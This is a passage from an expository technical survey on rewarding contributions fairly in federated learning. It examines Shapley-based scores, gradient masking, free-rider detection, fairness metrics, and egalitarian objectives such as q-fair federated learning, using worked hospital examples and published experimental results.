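Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, use a reputation score to detect free-riders, parties that upload random numbers to get the model without contributing. The server compares each party's update with the combined update and keeps a running average of the similarity as that party's reputation. It permanently removes any party whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share. Each remaining party receives the largest entries of the combined update, and the number of entries is proportional to its reputation.

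In the same year, Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, connected this kind of score to the Shapley value. They define the value of a coalition S as the similarity between its members' combined update and everyone's:

v(S) = cos(u_S, u_N)

A party's cosine gradient Shapley value is its Shapley value under this definition. With N parties there are about 2^N coalitions to compare, so the server uses an approximation, the similarity of the party's own update to the combined one. The full method has five steps:

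1. **Combine.** The server scales every update to the same length Γ, so that nobody gains influence by sending larger numbers. It then computes u_N = the sum over all parties of r_i × u_i, where r_i is party i's weight from the previous round.
2. **Score.** Party i's score is ψ_i = cos(u_i, u_N).
3. **Smooth.** The new weight is α × r_i + (1 − α) × ψ_i, divided by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the experiments α is 0.95, so one noisy round changes little.
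4. **Mask.** The server works out a quota for each party, q_i = D × tanh(βr_i) / max_j tanh(βr_j), rounded down. Here D is the number of parameters. It keeps the q_i largest entries of u_N, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero.
5. **Return.** The party adds the masked update to its own model.

Tanh levels off at 1, so a higher β brings the quotas closer together. If three parties have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the first two always get every entry. The third gets 52% of them with β = 1, 57% with β = 2 and 96% with β = 10.

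With ten parties training on MNIST digits, scoring with the approximation took about 5 seconds. A version of Song's contribution index took 11,938 seconds, 141 times as long as the training, even though it only sampled the joining orders.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the approximation's error, but it is too loose to be of much use. The bound is I × Γ², where I must be large enough that |u_i · u_N| is at least 1/I for every party i. If the weights are positive, neither update is longer than Γ, so |u_i · u_N| is at most Γ² and the bound is at least 1. The exact values of all the parties add up to only 1.

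The simulation is better evidence. On random updates, the approximation was faster and more accurate than sampling. However, random updates are nearly at right angles to each other, so all the parties contribute about equally, and the simulation doesn't show what happens when some updates duplicate others.

### A demonstration with wrong labels

To show how the masking works, Xu and colleagues gave five parties 600 MNIST images each and corrupted some of the labels of three of them. With β = 1, the averages over training were:

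| Party | Corrupted labels | Score | Entries withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| 4 | None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 5 | None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

The server ranked the parties correctly without a validation set. Parties 4 and 5 ended with the lowest training error and the models closest to the server's. The other three parties' models were further from the server's, and the more wrong labels a party had, the further away its model was.

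The penalty rises steeply, since a party with one in five labels wrong loses over 40% of its score. But the share of entries withheld overstates how much of the update the party loses, because the server withholds the smallest entries. If the combined update is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.02), a party with a quota of one half receives (0.5, −0.3, 0, 0), which retains 97% of the update's squared length.

### What the fairness theorem guarantees

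Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a party with a higher weight gets a model with a training error no higher than that of a party with a lower weight. Let δ_i be the distance between party i's model and the server's. For parties i and j in a given round, the theorem requires that

- the server's model is close to a point where small changes in the parameters no longer affect the error,
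- the error function meets some regularity conditions,
- party i's weight is at least as high as party j's, and
- in the previous round, δ_j was larger than δ_i by at least twice the length of the update that party i now receives.

The last condition assumes much of what we would want to prove. Party i's model must already be clearly closer to the server's than the other party's is, and the theorem then guarantees that one more round will not reverse the order. It doesn't show that masking creates the gap, and it applies to training error, whereas a hospital cares about accuracy on new patients. Xu and colleagues rely on experiments for the rest, and report that the parties' results follow their contributions even without imposing these conditions.

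### When the most useful update is an unusual one

Similarity scores work well when the updates that disagree with the others are the poor ones, but an update can also disagree because it comes from different data. Suppose that hospitals A and B have the same patient types and send identical updates, while hospital C has different patients and sends an update at right angles to theirs. With equal weights, the combined update points twice as far in A's direction as in C's. The scores are 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 each for A and B and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for C, or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 as shares of the total.

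The exact cosine gradient Shapley values are 0.399, 0.399 and 0.202, so the approximation is very accurate here. The problem is the definition of value, which rewards agreement with the majority. C gets about half as much credit as A, although C's Shapley value based on patient types is higher (4, compared with 3 for A).

The weights can make this worse, because C's update counts for less in the next round's combined update, so its similarity falls again. If the directions never changed, C's weight would shrink towards zero, and the server would eventually expel it under Xu and Lyu's rule.

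In practice the directions do change as the model learns. When Xu and colleagues gave three parties different numbers of digit classes, the party with the most classes received a low score at first, but the server soon corrected it. Still, Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) warn of the same weakness in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, since comparison with the average can undervalue parties that hold rare classes.

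One remedy is to score each class separately. ShapFed, a method by Tastan, Fares and colleagues, does this using only the last layer of the network, which has a separate set of parameters for each class. For each class, the server measures how closely a party's changes match the combined changes. A party that has data on only two diseases can therefore get a high score for those two. The server then averages the scores across classes.

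Ukaye and colleagues go further and divide the credit for each class among the parties whose models have learned it. Their server starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximize a party's model's confidence that the image belongs to a given class. A model trained on many examples of the class should reach a higher confidence score than one trained on few. The server subtracts a baseline taken from the joint model, calculates each party's share of the total for that class, and averages the shares over all classes.

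These choices can be compared by treating the ten patient types as ten classes. The table assumes the ideal case, in which a party gets full marks for the classes it holds and none for the others, and gives each hospital's share of the total score:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each party's own model | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of whole updates | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
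| Similarity class by class | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Share of each class | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only the last row matches the Shapley values of 3, 3 and 4. It matches because sharing each class equally among its holders is the same calculation as the shortcut for Shapley values when value is the number of types covered. However, Ukaye and colleagues use their scores to weight the updates, and everyone receives the same joint model. A federation that wanted graded rewards would have to add them.

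### Parties whose patients differ

Scoring by class doesn't help if hospitals diagnose the same diseases in different kinds of patient. Researchers call this covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently even if the labels are the same. Yu, Lin and colleagues studied it in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025), using American health records for predicting pancreatic cancer, with each state as a party. They found that a state's share of the data tracked the accuracy it reached alone more closely than any of three existing scores did, including those of Lyu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

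Yu and colleagues conclude that explicit scores are unreliable in this setting. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because solo accuracy differs from contribution, and a good score should sometimes depart from solo accuracy, as C's does. But their warning is reasonable, because similarity and validation scores have no built-in way to recognise a valuable but unusual group of patients.

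Their alternative, FedAKD, does without scores. It uses distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions:

1. Each party trains its own model on its data, with the joint model as a teacher.
2. It picks out the examples that its own model now labels correctly.
3. It trains a copy of the joint model on those examples only, with its own model as the teacher.
4. The server averages the copies, weighting them by dataset size.

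The second step is there because, in the health records, correctly labelled patients looked similar from state to state, while wrongly labelled ones differed much more. Each party ends up with a personal model that reflects its own data. But the server also sends everyone the complete joint model in each round, so a weak contributor can use that instead.

*CoRe-Fed*, by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), also deals with differences in parties' data and sends everyone the same model. Its server gives more weight to parties whose internal representation of the data matches the joint one, and to parties that have taken part less often in recent rounds. At one setting, a party present in half of those rounds counts twice as much as an equally well-matched party present in all of them. This weighting changes how much a party influences the model, but not the reward it receives.

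### Other ways to grade what comes back

A drawback of masking is that the models drift apart, because each party adds a different update. The server then combines updates computed from different starting points. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested masking with five parties and noisy labels and found that it can fail to converge, meaning that the models don't settle at a low error. Several later methods try to keep the models closer together.

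Lin and colleagues send complete models, but send them more often to parties that contribute more. At first, everyone gets the same model while the server estimates contributions. This phase ends when a statistical test no longer detects change in the estimates, which took 55 rounds in an example with 30 parties. In each later round, the server randomly draws parties to receive and train the latest model, while the others keep their old one. In each draw, party i's probability of being chosen is proportional to exp(ψ_i / β), where ψ_i is its estimated contribution.

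With contributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and one draw per round, the third party receives the latest model about every 16 rounds if β is 0.1, and every three or four rounds if β is 1. Either way, it eventually gets a model as good as anyone's. The reward for contributing more is getting better models sooner, which helps if the hospitals use the model during training but matters very little if they only need the final version.

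Lin and colleagues also compute contributions by a Shapley formula, with u_S · u_N as the value of a coalition. This value is the sum of the members' individual values, so a party adds the same amount regardless of the order in which it joins. Averaging over joining orders therefore changes nothing, and the formula does not reduce the credit for duplicated data. If the three hospitals' datasets are the same size, they again get shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

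**The share of others' updates.** In Wu and colleagues' method, each party receives the average of its own update and a random selection of the other parties'. The fraction of the others' updates that it gets is

min{(p_i / p_ceil)^(1 − κ), 1}

with the resulting number of updates rounded up. Here p_i is the party's contribution by any measure the group chooses, p_ceil is a fixed ceiling, and κ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone gets everything. With ten parties, one that contributes half the ceiling gets five of the nine other updates if κ is 0 and seven if κ is 0.5. For three hospitals the method is crude, because any contributor gets either one or both of the others' updates.

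The ceiling is fixed because, if the server measured everyone against the top contributor, the parties could all contribute equally little and still receive everything.

Wu and colleagues show that poor updates can spread from one model to another. If even one party contributes less than the ceiling, the researchers cannot guarantee that any model, including the top contributor's, reaches the lowest possible error. They therefore add a recovery step, in which each party has a small probability q of receiving a complete reference model in any round. They prove that all the models then approach the optimum in the long run if the error functions are bowl-shaped, which those of neural networks are not.

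This step weakens the grading. In an experiment with 50 parties, a party that contributed very little reached only 4.6% accuracy on a 100-class task when κ and q were both 0. With q = 0.01, each party receives ten complete models on average over 1,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues saw the weak party's model improve after a recovery and then get worse again, but nothing prevents such a party from saving the better version.

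**Parts of the network.** *FedSAC* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives weaker contributors a smaller network. A neural network is made of small units called neurons, each with its own parameters. The server switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the error on a validation set rises. It scales these increases to add up to 100 and uses them as the neurons' importance scores. Each party then gets neurons whose total importance equals its reputation, which is 100 for the party with the highest solo accuracy and falls off exponentially for the others.

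The server hands out neurons starting with the least important, so even weak contributors help to train many of them. Suppose five neurons have importances of 1, 4, 10, 25 and 60. A party with a reputation of 40 gets the first four, whose importances add up to 40. It then holds most of the network but lacks the most important neuron. When combining the results, the server averages each parameter only over the parties that received it.

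FedSAC has a fairness theorem similar to the one for masking, but the theorem's assumptions are very restrictive. In effect, they require the error to depend only on the distance from the best parameters, so that it rises equally fast in every direction. The separate proof that training converges assumes that the server sends out every neuron equally often. That is hard to reconcile with reserving the most important neurons for the strongest contributors, unless the ranking of the neurons keeps changing.

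**Networks of adjustable width.** *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) trains one network that also works when cut down to a fraction of its width. In each training step, a party updates both the full network and a narrower version of random width, so that the network learns to make predictions at every width. After training, the server gives wider versions to parties that contributed more. Because all parties train the same network, their models don't diverge from one another as they do with masking.

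The range of widths must include a network weak enough that the least accurate party gains no more accuracy than the most accurate one. If the parties reach between 60% and 80% accuracy alone and the full network reaches 90%, the most accurate party gains 10 points, so the server needs a version that is at most 70% accurate for the least accurate party.

Every party trains the full network, so any of them could keep it. *Aequa* therefore assumes that each party trains inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer whose contents the owner cannot read. Hospitals would need suitable hardware and have to trust its manufacturer. In return, giving parties models of different quality no longer requires sending anyone a damaged update during training.

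ShapFed sends each party a mixture of the joint model and the party's own model. Party i receives γ_i × w_s + (1 − γ_i) × w_i, where w_s holds the joint model's parameters, w_i holds the party's own, and γ_i is the party's contribution score. If a parameter is 6 in the joint model and 2 in the party's own, a party with a score of 0.75 receives 5.

### Can a party recover what the server withheld?

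That depends in part on what a low-scoring party receives during training:

| Method | What a low score reduces | When the party can get the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Entries of the combined update | Never |
| Chance of the latest model | How often it arrives | Whenever the server draws the party |
| Share of others' updates | Number of updates | With probability q in each round |
| Parts of the network | Important neurons | Never |
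| Adjustable width | Width of the final network | Only inside sealed hardware |
| Mixture | Weight of the joint model | Whenever it can work out its score |

The mixture is the easiest to undo. A party knows its own parameters and the ones it received, so if it also knows its score, it can solve for the joint model. In the example, the joint model's parameter is (5 − 0.25 × 2) / 0.75 = 6. If the party doesn't know its score, it can try different values and keep the one whose model does best on its own patients.

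A party that never receives the full model can still use its own data to further train the model it receives as a reward. The methods of Lyu and colleagues and of Xu and Lyu build this in, because a party always keeps its own update in full and the server limits only what it gets from others. In the later masking method, a party adds only what the server sends during training, but afterwards it can keep adjusting every parameter, including those whose entries the server set to zero.

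How much quality this restores depends on whether the party's own data contains the missing information. Party 3 in the demonstration would probably gain little, because 60% of its labels are wrong. A hospital whose good scans scored low because they were unusual could relearn a great deal about its own patients, but not about types of patients it has never seen. The effect of masking is therefore likely to last longest for parties with poor data.

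A small or narrow network poses a different problem because it has learned from everyone's data and mainly lacks capacity. Its owner can add neurons and train them on its own scans. This training starts from features that the whole federation helped to learn, so it may need far fewer examples than training from scratch.

The noise method for regression models doesn't have this weakness. A stricter test of federated methods would compare the models only after every party had trained the model it received as a reward on its own data until accuracy stopped improving. If the difference between the models disappeared by then, it would give parties no lasting reason to contribute more.

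## How is collaborative fairness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most experiments compare the parties' models as soon as joint training ends. They sum up fairness in one number, the Pearson correlation between what the parties contributed and what they received. If party i contributes x_i and receives y_i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the correlation is

[sum of (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)] / √[sum of (x_i − x̄)² × sum of (y_i − ȳ)²]

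The Pearson correlation between parties' contributions and rewards is 1 when rewards rise in a straight line with contributions, and −1 when they fall in a straight line. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) used this measure early on. It based a party's contribution on its solo accuracy and its willingness to share, and used its final accuracy as the reward. Xu and Lyu kept only solo accuracy as the contribution, because it is the same under every method and so lets methods be compared. In their example, three parties contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score 1, while rewards of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.91.

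### What the correlation leaves out

Suppose three parties reach accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% alone, and 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.2% after collaborating. The correlation between the two sets of accuracies is 1, although the three final models are almost equally accurate. It would also be 1 if the parties ended with 30%, 40% and 50%, each doing worse than it did alone.

Solo accuracy also ignores the other parties' data, so the measure can conflict with the fairness conditions. Hospitals A, B and C have solo values of 6, 6 and 4. The Shapley-based rule with an exponent of 1 meets all four conditions and gives them models worth 7.5, 7.5 and 10, but the correlation between these rewards and the solo values is −1, the worst possible score. Rewards equal to the solo values would score 1 despite violating two of the conditions. The conflict is milder when one party's data is larger or cleaner than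 another's, as in many experiments, because the same parties then tend to rank highest by both standards.

The measure can also be circular. FedSAC, which gives weaker contributors a smaller network, sets each party's reputation from its solo accuracy. A high correlation with solo accuracy therefore confirms that the method works as designed, but not that solo accuracy is a fair basis for rewards. Yu and colleagues add that a real federation may not know these solo results in advance.

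### Fairness, accuracy and computing time compared

Xu and colleagues compared their masking method, which withholds entries of the combined update from low-scoring parties, with several other methods. They used two image datasets (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs) and two sets of film reviews, and split the images among the parties in three ways. The first, an even split, gives the parties similar data. The second makes dataset sizes follow a power law, so a few parties hold much more data than the rest. The third gives every party the same amount of data, but the number of classes rises from one for the first party to all ten for the last.

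This table gives the correlations for ten parties, multiplied by 100, and the extra computing time on CIFAR-10:

| Basis for the reward | MNIST, even | MNIST, sizes | MNIST, classes | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, sizes | CIFAR-10, classes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (federated averaging) | −46 | 55 | 24 | 18 | 97 | 99 | 7 |
| Taking turns | 84 | 71 | −27 | 31 | 1 | 91 | 5 |
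| Dataset size | 89 | 99 | 65 | −23 | 92 | 45 | 5 |
| Validation accuracy | 84 | 92 | 81 | 78 | 73 | 81 | 302 |
| Shapley values of updates | 85 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 80 | 100 | 58,836 |
| Distance between updates | 84 | 98 | 100 | 78 | 94 | 95 | 5 |
| Similarity of updates (masking, β = 1) | 94 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 55 |

Across all 11 settings, including 20 parties on MNIST and five on each set of reviews, masking had an average fairness score of 96, compared with 92 for the Shapley values and 33 for federated averaging. Computing the Shapley values took over 16 hours on CIFAR-10, 84 times as long as training. Plain distance between updates averaged 93 and required almost no computation, but its models were less accurate.

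The accuracies complete the picture. Each cell gives the parties' average, with the best party's accuracy in brackets:

| | MNIST, even | MNIST, classes | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 91 (91) | 53 (92) | 46 (47) | 31 (44) |
| Federated averaging | 93 (94) | 53 (93) | 48 (48) | 32 (47) |
| Validation accuracy | 90 (92) | 34 (44) | 39 (41) | 22 (40) |
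| Masking, β = 1 | 96 (97) | 74 (95) | 61 (62) | 35 (54) |

On MNIST with uneven classes, the method based on validation accuracy scored 81 for fairness, even though its best party ended at 44% accuracy and one party could reach 92% alone. That result is unfair to the stronger party and would fail individual rationality by a wide margin. With masking in the same setting, the average accuracy rose by 21 points and the best accuracy by only three. The weaker parties gained most, which the correlation of 95 does not show.

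### Why federated averaging scored both 99 and −46

Federated averaging is not designed to reward contribution, yet it scored 97 and 99 on the two uneven CIFAR-10 splits. Even q-FFL, which is designed to equalise the parties' performance, scored 94 on the split with uneven classes.

Federated averaging gives every party the same model, so they should all have the same accuracy on a common test set, and the correlation would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero. However, the published accuracies differ, and they are close to what the parties reached alone. The average is 32% and the best is 47%, compared with 31% and 44% for solo training. The most likely explanation is that the researchers tested each party's model after training it further on that party's own data, which would pull it back towards the solo model. If so, the score of 99 means only that parties who did well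 alone still did well.

This would also explain some of masking's accuracy advantage, because a party under masking never adds its own raw update and its final model would not have drifted back in the same way.

The −46 has a different cause. On the even MNIST split, all ten parties reach about 91% alone, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between them. Two unrelated lists of ten numbers show a correlation of at least 0.46, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. Because the datasets are equally large, rewards based on dataset size should amount to federated averaging here. The two methods do reach the same average and best accuracies, yet one scores 89 and the other −46.

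Xu and Lyu note that the correlation is undefined when all contributions are identical, and say that everyone should then get the same reward. With an even split, contributions are nearly identical, so the fair outcome is equal accuracy, which a correlation cannot detect. Results from five parties are also hard to judge, because chance alone produces a correlation above 0.88 or below -0.88 one time in 20. Hospitals would learn more from a table of each party's accuracy before and after collaborating than from any of these scores.

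Fairness scores from different papers may be based on different rewards. Lin and colleagues measure how out of date each party's models are during training. On five datasets with noisy labels, federated averaging scored between −0.21 and 0.02 by this measure, and their own method scored between 0.36 and 0.68.

### Sampling error

Replacing solo accuracy with Shapley values would remove the conflict with the fairness conditions, if the server can calculate those values reliably. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* that values estimated from a sample of joining orders can break the symmetry condition. When they duplicated training examples, the two copies of an example often received different values.

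They also tested ten parties with 100 hotel reviews each, taking 1,300 measurements of how much a party added to a group. On average, estimates from ordinary sampling differed from the true Shapley values by only 3.5%, but they put 6.6 of the 45 pairs of parties in the wrong order. The parties held random samples of the same reviews, so their true values were close together. An error of this size would hardly affect a payment, but it could change which party gets the full model.

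Their remedy starts from a fidelity score for each party:

f_i = (|φ_i| + ξ)² / (variance of the estimate)

Here φ_i is the Shapley value, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the score usable when the value is near zero. The method always measures the party with the lowest f_i next. It also samples more often from group sizes where a party tends to add a lot. This reduced the average error to about 1.2% and the misordered pairs to between 1.4 and 2.4.

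In a small federation, the server can avoid sampling error by evaluating every coalition. Ten parties form 1,023 coalitions, fewer than the 1,300 additions measured in the test. Sampling error is a serious obstacle mainly for larger groups.

### Sensitivity to the way updates are combined

Computing the scores exactly doesn't help if they depend on technical choices that have nothing to do with the parties. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-10 evenly among five parties and randomly labelled a rising share of each party's images. They scored the parties by the similarity of their updates to the combined update and by estimated Shapley values. They repeated this under several rules for combining updates, including Krum, a defence against sabotage that adopts the single update closest to its nearest neighbours.

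| Random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, federated averaging | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Similarity, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Shapley, federated averaging | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Shapley, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

Under federated averaging, similarity ranks the parties correctly, though the party with all random labels still gets 80% of the top score. Under Krum, it ranks the two worst parties highest. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum does not reliably pick the least bad update when nearly everyone's labels are noisy. If it often picks an update from one of the noisiest parties, those parties are compared with themselves or with each other.

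The Shapley estimates followed no clear order under either rule. Under federated averaging, they varied by about 0.03 to 0.06 between runs, more than the parties differed on average.

In another test, one party held 51% of the data. It received 56% of the total similarity score but only 19% of the Shapley score, slightly less than an equal share. Pejo and colleagues take the steadiness of the Shapley scores as a sign that they measure quality rather than quantity. But the same estimator barely distinguished clean labels from random ones, so it may have been too insensitive to separate the parties. If rewards were proportional to scores, this party's share of the total would be 37 percentage points higher under the similarity score than under the Shapley score.

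The learning algorithm also matters. *Hierarchically Fair Federated Learning* (2020) added up the Data Shapley values of each party's examples and found that the totals varied considerably between algorithms. One party's total was negative under two of them.

### Rare data and random noise

Similarity scores do not distinguish unusual data from noise. Hospital C, whose update was at right angles to A's and B's, scored 0.45, while A and B each scored 0.89. A free-rider sending random numbers in C's place would score about the same as C, because its update would also be nearly at right angles to A's and B's.

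The free-rider's score is above zero only because the combined update includes its own. Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, studied this bias. If K parties' updates are averaged with equal weights, noise at right angles to the rest scores approximately

|u_i| / (K × |ū|)

where |u_i| is the length of the noise and |ū| the length of the average update. Honest updates shrink as the model approaches its final state, so |ū| falls and the noise scores higher. In their MNIST experiment, with ten parties per round, |ū| fell from 1.73 in round 2 to 0.43 in round 10, and the score for noise rose from 0.12 to 0.50. When they paid everyone above a fixed threshold equally, the attackers captured about 2.4 times as much of the reward as when payment followed the exact scores. Scaling all updates to the same length, as Xu and colleagues do, limits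 the effect but does not remove it.

One correction is to compare each party's update only with the other parties' updates. This lowers the free-rider's score to about zero, but it also lowers C's score to about zero.

A similarity score can reward a party for withholding its rare cases. Suppose the updates from parties A and B point in a direction learned from common diseases. Party C has equal numbers of common and rare cases, and its update points halfway between that direction and one at right angles to it. With equal weights, A and B each score 0.97 and C scores 0.86, which gives C 31% of the total. If C trains only on its common cases, all three updates agree and C's share rises to a third. Under masking with β = 1, its quota rises from 90% of the entries to all of them.

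The joint model then learns nothing about the rare disease. This hurts C less than the others, because C can still train the finished model on its own rare cases. C's gain is small, and it is calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment, but it gives C an incentive to withhold those cases.

Scores based on accuracy can undervalue rare data too. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call a party that holds most or all of the examples of a class a Maverick. They argue that per-round leave-one-out and Shapley scores are low for Mavericks early in training, because Mavericks' updates differ so much from what the model needs at that stage. Later, when progress depends on small improvements to single classes, their scores rise to about the same level as other parties', but a total over all rounds still includes the low early scores.

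Their argument relies on approximations, and they judge fairness by whether a party's share of the score matches its share of the data. That test would also favour a hospital with thousands of near-identical scans. Their method for choosing who trains in each round provides better evidence that the scores miss something. It brings in Mavericks when the model can benefit from them, and it sped up training by at least 26.9% under federated averaging.

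Other papers have tried to correct the scores directly. *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) adds a measure of diversity to the similarity score. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a scheme for sharing high-speed rail data, also criticizes rewards based on sample size and similarity, because a few rare samples may improve a model more than many redundant ones.

### Contributions to more than accuracy

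All these scores treat a better model as a more accurate one. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, also scored parties by their contributions to three other properties:

- **Group fairness**, here meaning that the model makes a given prediction equally often for different groups, such as men and women.
- **Reliability**, the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
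- **Resilience**, the share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attempt to mislead the model.

The experiments used census records, photographs and film reviews, with four or 20 parties. With 20 parties, the rank correlation between parties' contributions to accuracy and their contributions to any other property was always between -0.08 and 0.08. Pejo concludes that the properties are largely independent and that no single score is enough for a fair reward.

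Noise may account for part of this result. With 20 parties, each contribution is small and hard to estimate reliably, and two unreliable estimates would correlate weakly even if they measured the same quantity. With four parties, the correlations were larger, from −0.39 to 0.31. The most negative correlations came from photographs split unevenly among the parties, where parties that improved accuracy tended to reduce resilience. The model trained on those photographs became more accurate but much easier to mislead, so a party that changed the model more would score higher on accuracy and lower on resilience.

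Hospitals may well care about all four properties, since scanners produce noisy images and a model should not neglect one group of patients. They could agree on a weight for each property and value each coalition by the weighted sum. Because Shapley values are additive, each hospital's reward would be the same weighted sum of its four Shapley values. The calculation is easy, but the hospitals would have to agree on how much accuracy to give up for resilience.

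### Scoring parties whose updates are hidden

Every method so far requires access to each party's update. Many federations prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by revealing only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot score parties by similarity or work out what a particular pair of them would achieve together.

Pejó and Jaramillo Velez describe what is still possible. Let M_0 be the model before the round, U_i party i's update and M the joint model afterwards. Party i knows all three, so it can calculate two scores for itself:

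Include-one-in: eval(M_0 + U_i) − eval(M_0)

Leave-one-out: eval(M) − eval(M − U_i)

Both require a common test set, and both ask parties to grade themselves. The researchers therefore propose a third score, Evaluate-Everyone-Else, in which each party tests the models on its own data and reports how much the joint model improves on its own. Party i's score is the sum of the other parties' reports:

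EEE_i = the sum over all j ≠ i of [eval_j(M) − eval_j(M_0 + U_j)]

For example, hospital A's score is B's gain from the collaboration plus C's gain. If all three hospitals measure value by the number of patient types covered, A and B each gain 10 − 6 = 4 and C gains 10 − 4 = 6. A and B therefore each score 10 and C scores 8, so C ranks last although its Shapley value is the highest. When everyone uses the same test, the formula reduces to a constant plus party i's solo value, so it always ranks parties by solo value.

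When parties use different test sets, the result depends on which patients each party tests on. If every hospital tests only on the patient types its own data already covers, no hospital gains anything and all the scores are zero.

Pejó and Jaramillo Velez split a breast cancer dataset among three parties, added a different amount of noise to each part, and found that their score was much closer to the Shapley values than the two self-assessments were. But parties that differ only in noise would probably rank the same by solo value and by Shapley value. A harder test would include duplicated data, or a party with patients no one else has.

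Encryption can hide even more than this. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets organisations combine the predictions of their finished models while keeping both the models and the individual predictions secret. A client pays for each joint prediction, and no one knows the correct answer at the time. Since the system has no objective way to measure whose model helped, it divides the fee equally.

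## Should equality, cost, privacy or time of joining affect the reward?

Suppose a fourth hospital, D, joins A, B and C. D bought its first scanner recently, so it has labelled scans of patient type 1 only, but it sees patients of all ten types. A and B already cover type 1, so D's Shapley value is 1/3, compared with 2.83 each for A and B and 4 for C. Under the exponent rule with ρ = 0.5, D gets a model worth 2.9. The full model is worth 10, and giving D a copy would take nothing away from the others.

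Whether D should get that copy depends on what rewards are for. A reward can be given to recognise what a party has earned (desert), to help where it does the most good (need), or to change what parties do (incentive). The case for Shapley-based rewards rests mainly on desert and incentive, while D's patients have a claim based on need.

### Training a model that serves everyone about equally well

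Egalitarian fairness is based on need. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) compares the shared model to a public policy and the parties to citizens. Each party has a loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A utilitarian would minimise the sum of these losses, while an egalitarian would minimise the largest one.

*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for results that are as uniform as possible. It separates this aim from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequality that benefits the worst off. If three hospitals could either all reach 70% accuracy or reach 75%, 85% and 95%, the first option is more uniform, even though every hospital does better under the second.

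Federated averaging minimises the average loss over all training examples. That is the right target only if future cases arrive in the same proportions as the training data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, call this assumption risky, because a phone may join the training only while it is charging or online, so the data can misrepresent the people who will use the model. Their method prepares for any mixture of the parties' data. It chooses the parameters w that minimise

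the maximum over λ of [the sum over all parties of λ_k × F_k(w)]

Here F_k(w) is the model's average loss on party k's data, and the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. If every mixture is allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the party with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest loss among the parties.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, offer an adjustable version, q-fair federated learning, which minimises

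the sum over all parties of p_k / (q + 1) × F_k(w)^(q + 1)

where p_k is usually party k's share of the examples. With q = 0, this is the ordinary average. With a higher q, the algorithm multiplies each party's pull on the parameters by F_k^q, so at q = 1 a party with twice the loss pulls twice as hard. As q grows, the worst-served party dominates and the objective approaches the agnostic one.

Mohri and colleagues use an example in a proof that shows a possible drawback of equality. Two hospitals of equal size have scans that look identical. Every patient with such a scan is ill at the first hospital, and half are ill at the second. The model must give all these scans the same probability of illness, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.

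| Objective | Predicted probability of illness | Loss at the first hospital | Loss at the second hospital | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging (q = 0) | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Agnostic | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agnostic model lowers the second hospital's loss by 0.14 and raises the first hospital's by 0.41. No model can bring the second hospital's loss below 0.69, because its scans don't reveal who is ill. A high loss can therefore mean that a hospital's cases are hard, and then equalizing the losses mostly harms other patients. It can also mean that a hospital's labels are wrong, and then these methods give the most influence to the worst data.

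On real data, the price was usually lower. Li and colleagues chose a q for each of four datasets and compared the results with q = 0. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, and each "tenth" is a tenth of the devices:

| Dataset | q | Average | Worst tenth | Best tenth |
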